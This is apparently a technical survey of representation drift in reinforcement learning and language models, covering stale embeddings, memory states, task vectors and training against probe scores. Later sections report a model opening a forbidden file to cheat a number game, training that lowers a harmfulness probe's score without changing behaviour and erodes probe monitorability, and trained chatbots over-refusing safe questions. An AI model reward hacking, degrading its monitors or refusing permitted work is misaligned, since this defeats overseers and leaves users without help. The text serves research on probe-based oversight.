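The rule is to keep the data that the vectors came from and treat the vectors as temporary. For the cup robot, the permanent data are the goal pictures, the labelled images used to fit the reward head, and the camera images and actions of past episodes. After each encoder update, the robot encodes the goals again, refits the head and recomputes any other features it has saved. Search engines do the same when they backfill a gallery, but a robot's objective usually depends on thousands of images, where a gallery may hold billions. (Refitting a head while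 the model trains on that head's score raises a separate problem.)

The encoder's exact input has to be reproducible from the record, so the cropping and resizing settings should be stored with the images. Each saved vector also needs its encoder's version number, so that a program can block comparisons between vectors from different versions. Heights from a motion tracker or points in a game come from outside the network, so they never need recomputing. A reward calculated from features has to be recomputed when the encoder changes, even though it is also stored as a plain number.

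### Memory states from older weights

Some agents also save the contents of their memory. A recurrent network keeps a vector h that summarises what it has seen and updates it at every step:

hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, xₜ)

The cup robot might use such a memory to keep track of which shelf someone pointed to. To train on a stretch from the middle of an old episode, it needs a starting value of h, but the value it saved during the episode was computed with older weights.

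Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in an agent called R2D2. Many copies of the agent play at once and store their experience, while a central learner trains on it. The learner's weights are always newer than the weights the copies used when they recorded the experience, which causes both representation drift and stale memory states.

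Running the current network from the beginning of the episode would give the right h, but this is slow for long episodes. Kapturowski and colleagues compared faster options. The learner can start with h at zero or with the stored h. Either start can include a burn-in, in which the network runs over up to 40 recorded steps to build up its memory before training on the next 80.

They measured the mismatch by its effect on the Q-values, the network's estimates of total future reward for each action. Let ĥ be the memory state that the learner reaches during replay, h the state recorded at the same moment of play, and q the current network's Q-values for a given memory state. The measure is

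ΔQ = ‖q(ĥ) − q(h)‖ / |max q(ĥ)|

where the maximum covers all actions and steps in the sequence. If the replayed state gives two actions values of 10 and 8, the recorded state gives them 9 and 8, and 10 is the highest value in the sequence, ΔQ is 0.1. Both sets of values come from the same weights, so the measure leaves out the ordinary improvement of the network between playing and training.

On several three-dimensional navigation and memory tasks, starting from zero produced by far the largest differences, which shrank towards the end of each sequence but stayed well above those for the stored state. Burn-in after a zero start reduced the difference at the first trained steps and had little effect on later ones, but it still improved the agent's performance. Kapturowski and colleagues suspect that burn-in prevents harmful updates from the inaccurate outputs that follow a zero start. Starting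 from the stored state gave clearer and more consistent gains, and combining it with burn-in gave the smallest differences at the end of the sequence and the most reliable performance.

A weakness of the measure is that the recorded state it uses for comparison is itself stale. A replay that starts from the stored state without burn-in necessarily has zero difference at its first step, so the later steps are more informative.

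The finished agent, R2D2, used both techniques. It quadrupled the previous best result on 57 Atari games, exceeded human-level performance on 52 of them, and matched the best result on 30 three-dimensional tasks. These scores are weaker evidence about staleness than the comparison of starting states, because R2D2 differed from earlier agents in other ways.

Burn-in works better the faster errors in h shrink. If an error shrinks by 10% per step, 1.5% of it remains after 40 steps, but at 1% per step, 67% remains. A robot that has to remember an instruction from 500 steps ago needs the stored state or a replay of the whole episode. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2023) adapted R2D2 to a single actor with a longer burn-in and shorter training sequences.

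Recomputing memory states isn't always worthwhile. In *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization*, Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues (2022) recomputed them for an agent that trains only on its latest experience. The improvement was slight, and they thought it probably didn't justify another pass over all the data. But on their main task the agent discarded each batch of experience after 32 updates, so its stored states never became very old.

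### How Dreamer refreshes its stored states

DreamerV3 recomputes old states as a by-product of training. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the agent stores its internal states while it collects data and starts each replayed sequence from one of them. As it trains on the sequence, it computes new states from the stored images and writes those states back into the replay buffer.

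A batch contains 16 sequences of 64 steps, or 1,024 states, and the buffer holds up to 5 million. With a full buffer and uniform sampling, training refreshes each state about once every 4,900 updates on average, and about 5% of the intervals between refreshes are more than three times as long. The agent can tolerate old states because each one only starts a sequence, which the network then recomputes from images. By contrast, a goal embedding of the same age would direct the robot's behaviour for the whole episode.

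The version in PyTorch's reinforcement learning library works similarly. PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell* describes a "generation-checked" operation for writing the new states back. The check presumably prevents the operation from writing a new state to a record that the buffer has since replaced.

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) uses DreamerV3 and two recent variants. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct the stored image, and that target never changes. NE-Dreamer learns to predict the encoder's features for the next image, and R2-Dreamer learns to match its state to the encoder's features for the current image. The targets in these variants change as the encoder trains, so the agent has to compute them from the stored images with its current encoder. Dreamer 4 avoids most of this work because Hafner and colleagues freeze the world model before they train the agent's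 behaviour inside it.

### Goals and rewards in replayed experience

An agent that learns to reach goals usually stores the goal and the reward with each step of experience. If both depend on an encoder that is still training, both go out of date. Nair and colleagues' algorithm stored past goals as vectors. It could have kept them current by storing a reference to each goal's picture and encoding the state and the goal together whenever it reused them.

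Many such agents also relabel their experience by replacing the original goal with another one. Suppose the cup robot aimed for the top shelf but put the cup on the middle one. The recording still shows how to reach the middle shelf, so the robot can use its last image as the goal and train on the episode as a success. It has to recompute the rewards anyway, since they now measure the distance to a different picture.

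Even if the goal picture stays the same, stored rewards can need recomputing when the features change. Suppose the robot recorded a reward of −0.5 because the features of the current image and the goal picture were 0.5 apart. If further training doubles all the features, the distance becomes 1.0 and the reward should be −1.0. In a batch that mixes the stored reward with newly calculated ones, the old scene would appear half as far from the goal as it should. Recomputing the reward corrects the training data immediately, but the value estimates learned from the old rewards need further training to match the new ones.

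*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) describes FB-CPR, an agent that controls a simulated human body and stores no rewards with its experience. With each step, it saves a vector describing the task it was pursuing. When it reuses the experience, it assigns a new task to some steps and keeps the stored task for the rest. It then computes a reward for resembling recorded human movement, using the current version of the network that scores the resemblance.

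### Task vectors in forward-backward representations

FB-CPR can pursue many different rewards without training again for each one, because it describes every task by a vector z. Its features come from two encoders:

- F(s, a, z), the forward features, describes where the agent will go after taking action a in state s and then pursuing task z.
- B(s′), the backward features, describes the state s′ as a destination.

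The product F(s, a, z) · B(s′) estimates how much time the agent will spend in s′, relative to how common s′ is in the training data, with later visits counting less. Multiplying by the reward r(s′) and averaging over states gives the value of an action:

Q(s, a) = average of F(s, a, z) · B(s′) r(s′) = F(s, a, z) · z

with z = average of r(s′)B(s′)

*Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) gives the same formula for z. In practice, the average is taken over a set of labelled states. FB-CPR uses z = B(g) for a single goal state g. To imitate a recorded movement, it averages B over the states in the recording. On 45 tasks defined by rewards, FB-CPR achieved 61% of the performance of agents trained separately for each task.

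The reward therefore reaches the agent only through z, whose meaning depends on B. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) gives the reward that a task vector represents:

R(s) = B(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ z, where C = average of B(s)B(s)ᵀ

Suppose training changes the backward features from B to AB, with A invertible. C becomes ACAᵀ, and a stale z now represents

(AB(s))ᵀ (ACAᵀ)⁻¹ z = B(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ A⁻¹ z

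which is the reward that the vector A⁻¹z used to represent. Recomputing the average from the labelled states gives Az, and the A⁻¹ cancels, which restores the original reward.

Four labelled images show this for the cup robot. Height and redness are each either 1 or −1, and the reward is the height.

| Height | Redness | Reward | Old B | Reward × old B | New B, after a swap | Reward × new B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
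| 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Average | | | | (1, 0) | | (0, 1) |

C is the identity matrix before and after the swap. The stale vector (1, 0) would reward redness under the new features, while the recomputed vector (0, 1) rewards height.

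The training loss doesn't prevent such changes, because it depends on F and B only through their products, and F can compensate for a change in B. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) scales z and B to a fixed length for stability, which rules out a general rescaling but still permits rotations and swaps.

In one experiment in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), the network that computes B stays fixed while the rest of an FB-CPR agent trains for 20 million steps. A task vector computed at the start of this run still represents the same task at the end. FB-CPR normally trains B throughout, so its task vectors need to be recomputed from the labelled states as B changes.

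### What recomputing costs

Suppose the cup robot's developers keep 2,000 labelled images for fitting the head, 1,200 anchor images for testing it, and 20 goal pictures. At 64 by 64 pixels, these take up about 40 megabytes. If the encoder processes 10,000 such images per second, it can re-encode them all in about 0.3 seconds, and fitting a linear head adds very little time. Re-encoding a full buffer of 5 million images would take 500 seconds.

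The table compares the extra computing time with the time spent on training, assuming two updates per second.

| Recompute | Objective's 3,220 images | Full buffer |
|---|---|---|
| After every update | 64% | 1,000 times the training time |
| Every 100 updates | 0.6% | 10 times the training time |
| Every 5,000 updates | 0.01% | 20% |
| Once a day | Less than 0.001% | 0.6% |

In the earlier example, the features turned by 0.001 radians per step, so the robot had to replace its goal embedding within 100 steps. Re-encoding every image that defines the objective this often would take 0.6% of the computation. The buffer needs no separate refresh if the agent saves the states it computes during training, as DreamerV3 does.

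With a large encoder that processes 50 images per second, encoding the objective's images takes 64 seconds and encoding the full buffer takes 28 hours. The developers could then encode the 20 goal pictures often, which takes 0.4 seconds each time, and refit the head less often.

FB-CPR's own figures are also modest. With 100,000 stored states, computing the rewards took about 7 seconds and computing the task vector about 3.

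### When the examples are missing or insufficient

Replay buffers overwrite their oldest contents. DreamerV3 collects about 50 million steps in a standard Atari run and can store 5 million, so it has overwritten nine-tenths of them by the end. The examples that define an objective therefore need their own storage. Privacy rules may still require developers to delete some of these examples.

An agent can sometimes collect new examples. In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025), the agent doesn't know its task at first. It chooses a task vector, acts on it, observes the reward and uses everything it has seen to choose the next vector. This requires a source of rewards during use. The cup robot wouldn't have one in a kitchen without a motion tracker.

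Surviving examples may also fail to represent the intended cases. If only the first and last of the four images in the table had survived, the cup would be high exactly when the room was red. The labels would still be correct, but the average would be (1, 1) under either encoder, and the robot would get as much reward for redness as for height.

Rare cases can have too little influence even in a large set of examples. The reward that z represents is the least-squares fit of the labelled rewards to the backward features, which weights every example equally. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that many ordinary states can outweigh the few with high rewards, so the fit ranks some states wrongly. Their method starts from the least-squares vector and adjusts it to widen the gap between high-reward and low-reward states.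 With forward-backward features, this raised the success rate in one simulated maze from 77.5% to 88.8%, but lowered it in another from 51.5% to 45.7%. The features stayed fixed in these tests, so a newly computed task vector can be inaccurate even without drift.

Recomputation also can't settle a distinction that is missing from the old labelled examples. Suppose the new encoder splits the height feature into one for held cups and one for shelved cups, as in the earlier example, and every labelled image of a raised cup shows it in the gripper. The shelf feature is zero in all the examples, so they don't determine its weight. The usual least-squares solution, which chooses the smallest weights that fit, sets that weight to zero, and the robot gets no reward for a cup on a shelf. The developers can find such gaps by looking for features that vary in recent camera images but stay constant in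 the labelled set. They then have to decide whether a cup on a shelf should count, and label some images accordingly.

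## When the objective itself changes the features

In most of the earlier examples, the features moved because of another training task. But a model can train on a score that a head computes from the model's own features. Training can then improve the score by changing what the model does or by changing the features that the head reads.

Developers use such scores when a property is easier to detect than to specify. Examples include the hallucination probes of Prasad and colleagues and probes for harmful text.

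### Two ways to lower a score

Suppose a chatbot gives one of two answers to a question, each half the time. A head scores their harmfulness at 0.8 and 0.2, so the average score is 0.5, and training tries to lower it. If p is the probability of the harmful answer and s₁ and s₂ are the two scores, a small training step changes the average by

(s₁ − s₂) × (change in p) + p × (change in s₁) + (1 − p) × (change in s₂)

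Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the average to 0.26. Lowering both scores by 0.24 also reduces it to 0.26, but the chatbot still gives the harmful answer as often as before. A score can therefore improve without any improvement in the behaviour it is meant to measure.

Fel and colleagues, who also proposed the five levels of reuse, derive the general form. Let p_θ(y) be the probability that a model with weights θ produces the output y, and let s_θ(y) be the score of y, computed from features that depend on the same weights. By the product rule, the gradient of the average score is

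Σ s_θ(y) ∇p_θ(y) + Σ p_θ(y) ∇s_θ(y)

where both sums cover all possible outputs. The first sum changes which outputs the model produces. The second changes the features, and so the score, of a given output. (In the full version, the score is a cost added up over the successive words of a text, and later words can count less.)

### Detaching the score

Developers can remove the second sum by detaching the score, which makes the training software treat it as a constant and ignore how it depends on the weights. This applies the stop-gradient from TD-MPC2's loss to a reward.

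Detaching doesn't freeze the encoder. Training on the first sum still changes the weights, and a language model uses the same weights to choose words and compute the features. After the next update, the chatbot's two answers might score 0.7 and 0.3 purely as a side effect.

Training can change a model's features even when the reward isn't computed from them. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* reports that the old probe did worse on each successive version of a model trained with rewards for coding. Du and colleagues found that, during training on mathematics, a feature for paragraph breaks strengthened as the reward rose, with a correlation of 0.93.

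Fel and colleagues measured the effect of detaching the probe's score on a language model that played a number game. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, which it could also read from a file it had been told not to open. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which it opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The researchers then subtracted a probe's score for forbidden actions from the reward. They computed the score from the current model with the gradient flowing through the score, from the current model with the score detached, or from a separate frozen model.

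All three versions almost eliminated the cheating, and the model solved 96 to 98% of the games honestly. But after 150 updates, the original probe's accuracy on the trained model fell from 98% to 57% in the version where the gradient flowed through the score, and to 87 to 90% in the others. The direction of a refitted probe turned by about 58 degrees in that version and by 41 to 49 degrees in the others. Detaching the score therefore removed the direct pressure on the features and prevented much of the damage to the old probe, but the features still moved a long way.

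### Four arrangements

A score also depends on whether the head stays fixed and on which model's features it reads.

| Head | Features it reads | Score of a given output during training | Gradient through the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Current model | Changes whenever the features move along w | Present unless detached |
| Refitted | Current model | Stays close to the labels, with an error that can grow between refits | Present unless detached |
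| Fixed | Frozen copy | Never changes | None |
| Refitted | Frozen copy | Changes only if the labelled examples or the fitting method change | None |

In the first arrangement, the objective changes with φ even though the stored weights w stay fixed, because the score is w · φ(x). After the cup robot's features swap, the same w rewards redness. In Chu's experiment, the same fixed shaping network worked better in the third arrangement than in the first.

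The fourth arrangement becomes useful when the model starts to produce outputs unlike those the head learned from. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* warns that a probe can classify its test examples well and still give almost the same reward to everything the current model writes, which leaves the model with almost nothing to learn from. Refitting on the same examples and features returns the same head, but labels for some of the new outputs could help the head tell those outputs apart.

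### Birds and backgrounds

Fel and colleagues use an image classifier that distinguishes land birds from waterbirds to show how an objective can cause drift. In the 2,066 training images, every land bird appears in front of land and every waterbird in front of water, so the classifier can label them all correctly using only the background. The test images show each of 256 birds on both backgrounds, and the main measure is accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird type and background has the lowest. Ordinary training of a DINOv2 encoder with a small classifier on top reached 51.6% on this measure.

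The remedy is a penalty on using the background:

1. The developers encode 64 birds, each on both backgrounds. The average difference between the water and land versions, scaled to length 1, gives the background direction v.
2. For each training image with features z, they calculate how much the classifier's output s would change if z moved slightly along v. This is ∇s(z) · v.
3. They square the result, multiply it by a strength λ and add it to the training loss.

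For a linear classifier with weights w, the penalty is λ(w · v)². It is zero when the classifier ignores the background direction.

With the encoder frozen, v continued to match the background direction, and all seven versions of the penalty gave a worst-group accuracy above 94%. When the encoder was trained too, a penalty on the original v still raised the accuracy, but the encoder began to represent the background along a different direction. The classifier could then ignore v and still use the background. Without the penalty, the background direction barely moved, so the penalty had caused the drift.

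Recomputing v from the same images every 100 steps let the penalty follow the background. The different versions then reached 93 to 97.7%.

Accuracy also depends on how developers compute v. In a test with a frozen encoder, using the average difference gave about 90% accuracy, while using the weight vector of a probe trained to detect the background gave about 80%. As in the earlier example of unsafe prompts, a probe may ignore a feature that changes with the background but is noisy. A penalty on the probe's direction would not stop the classifier from using that feature, whereas the average difference includes it.

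Some versions of the penalty use the product (∇s(z) · v)(z · v), where z · v is the strength of the background feature. Training can reduce this product by making the classifier ignore the background or by making the encoder stop representing it. Fel and colleagues scaled the gradient through z · v by a factor, where 0 removes it and 1 leaves it unchanged. The original background probe kept working at low values of this factor but failed abruptly above a critical value, which was lower for stronger penalties. Losing the background does not harm a bird classifier, but it would damage any other head or stored goal that depended on it.

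### How often to refresh the direction

A refresh helps only if it comes before the encoder has had time to rebuild much of the unwanted information elsewhere. Fel and colleagues explain the speed of this rebuilding with a small linear model. A fixed projection removes the direction that encodes an unwanted feature, which is the limiting case of a very strong penalty. Let u be the part of the head that survives the projection, and let β be the weight that the unwanted feature would have in the best possible prediction. If the inputs are independent and on the same scale, the first training step of size η restores

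η‖u‖²β

of that weight. The amount doesn't depend on any of the feature having survived, so rebuilding starts at once even after a perfect removal.

If the head stays fixed and the steps are small, the share restored after n steps is

1 − exp(−η‖u‖²n)

With η‖u‖² = 0.001, this gives 5% after 50 steps, 10% after 100, 39% after 500 and 99% after 5,000. With a refresh every 5,000 steps, the penalty would act on an almost empty direction most of the time.

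The bird classifier behaved similarly in a test of the product penalty. With a refresh every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first refresh and stayed there. With a refresh every 5,000 steps, the classifier's use of the background increased again between refreshes, and accuracy dropped further for a while after each one.

These intervals don't carry over to other systems, because the speed of rebuilding depends on the learning rate and on how much the unwanted feature would still improve the task loss. Once the classifier predicts well from the birds alone, its remaining errors have little to do with the background, and rebuilding slows. Each refresh can raise the loss again and restart the rebuilding.

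Sometimes a fixed direction is enough. Fel and colleagues used a similar penalty to stop a language model from learning to give in when a user disputes a correct answer. The penalty worked with both fixed and refitted directions. In a run they analysed in detail, the direction had turned by less than half a degree after 50 steps.

Frequent refitting does not guarantee success either. In a small simulated network, the researchers removed the unwanted direction completely and refitted it at least every 10 steps. The feature was then almost undetectable with a linear probe, but the network was 80% accurate, and it could have reached at most 65% without using the feature. Developers therefore also need a test of behaviour, such as the one with birds on the wrong background.

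### Probes refitted during training

Libon and colleagues, in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, trained chatbots with probe scores as the only signal about which behaviour to change. Two models that rarely refused harmful requests, one from the Mistral family and one from the Llama family, trained against harmfulness probes as follows:

1. The model writes answers to harmful and harmless requests.
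2. A probe gives each word-piece a score z, which is positive for harmful text. The loss is the average of max(0, 1 + z), so it pushes every score below −1.
3. The gradient flows through the score into the model. A second penalty keeps its answers to ordinary requests close to the original model's.
4. The current model re-encodes 1,500 stored answers with known labels, and the probe continues training on the new features.

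The last step is to refit the probe from stored examples, as described in the previous section. In a comparison run, the researchers skipped this step and kept the original probe. The probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The features of harmful and harmless answers had shifted together, much like the offset described earlier, so the old probe rated both as safe, although a new probe could still tell them apart.

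With continuous refitting, harmfulness fell substantially while general ability stayed close to its original level. Fitting a new probe from scratch after every update worked about as well, so fitting the probe to current features was the important thing.

The method also made a Qwen model more honest. On 100 prompts that pressured the model to contradict its stated beliefs, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several per layer. The model's general ability did not decline.

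However, a probe doesn't specify what a good answer looks like. The models trained for harmlessness almost never refused openly. One answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other answers were broken text. After honesty training, answers stayed coherent and on topic.

### A fixed direction on a frozen copy

Fel and colleagues later revisited the harmlessness experiment with the same two chatbots and training data. They replaced the probe loss with a reward based on the average difference between the features of harmful and safe answers. A frozen copy of the original model processed each new answer, and the size of the answer's features along this fixed direction determined the reward. No gradient flowed through the score, so training could lower it only by changing the text. They also tested a detached version that used the current model's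 features and recomputed the direction after every update.

The table compares versions of the chatbots that kept at least 95% of the original's general ability and answered at least 80% of a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. Harmfulness was measured on requests that were not used to choose these versions. Each cell gives the result for Mistral, then Llama.

| Training score | Harmfulness | Safe questions answered (%) | AUC of the original probe |
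|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.73, 0.72 | 98, 98 | 0.87, 0.87 |
| Refitted probe, gradient through the score | 0.21, 0.30 | 98, 90 | 0.64, 0.52 |
| Refitted direction on the current model, detached | 0.01, 0.02 | 80, 80 | 0.84, 0.85 |
| Fixed direction on a frozen copy | 0.01, 0.03 | 80, 86 | 0.84, 0.85 |

At matched general ability, the fixed direction on the frozen copy reduced harmfulness much more than the refitted probe did, but it also led the model to refuse more safe questions. The fixed direction left the original probe nearly as accurate as before, even though the harmfulness direction turned, as described earlier. Most of these results come from a single training run per setting.

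### Reconciling the two results

The two groups' results agree more than they seem to. Fel and colleagues also tried a fixed probe on the changing model, with the gradient flowing through the probe's score, and harmfulness stalled at 0.53 to 0.62 on a separate set of requests. Refitting the probe lowered harmfulness to 0.05 to 0.07, although the chatbots then answered only 36 to 52% of the safe questions. Both groups therefore found that this kind of training requires refitting the probe when it reads the changing model.

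The frozen copy alone can't explain the better results in the reply, because the refitted direction on the current model did about as well. The choice of direction made a large difference in a harder version of the harmfulness test, where the average-difference direction scored 0.02 to 0.04 and other probes on the same frozen copy scored 0.31 to 0.44.

The damage to the original probe came mainly from the gradient through the score. With this gradient, the probe's AUC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not the researchers refitted the probe used in training. When they used the same kind of probe as a detached reward, the AUC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86. In another test, a training loss based on the frozen copy left the original probe with an AUC of 0.82 for Mistral and 0.84 for Llama. Adding a gradient through a probe on the current model reduced these figures to 0.67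 and 0.74. New probes worked in both studies, so the models still contained the information about harmfulness. Developers who rely on an old head, or on several heads they can't refit, have more reason to avoid this gradient than developers who refit everything.

Keeping the score out of the gradient doesn't ensure that old probes keep working. An objective that doesn't use the features can even disturb them more than one that does. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compared probe scores with a separate text classifier as ways to decide which of two answers a model should prefer. The classifier reduced toxicity slightly more, to 0.11 compared with 0.14 to 0.15 for the probe scores. But it did more damage to probes that had played no part in training. Their AUC fell to 0.866, and even newly fitted probes reached only 0.770.

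Training with a frozen copy can also still change the text the model writes. Fel and colleagues continued training Mistral for 400 updates and Llama for 1,000 with the frozen reward. Measured harmfulness stayed at 0.01 and the original probe still worked, with an AUC of about 0.85. But the answers to harmful requests had become long moralising passages or strings of refusals, and the chatbots answered only 40% and 58% of the safe questions. They conclude that training on a frozen score still needs a limit on the length of the answers or on how far the model may move from the original.
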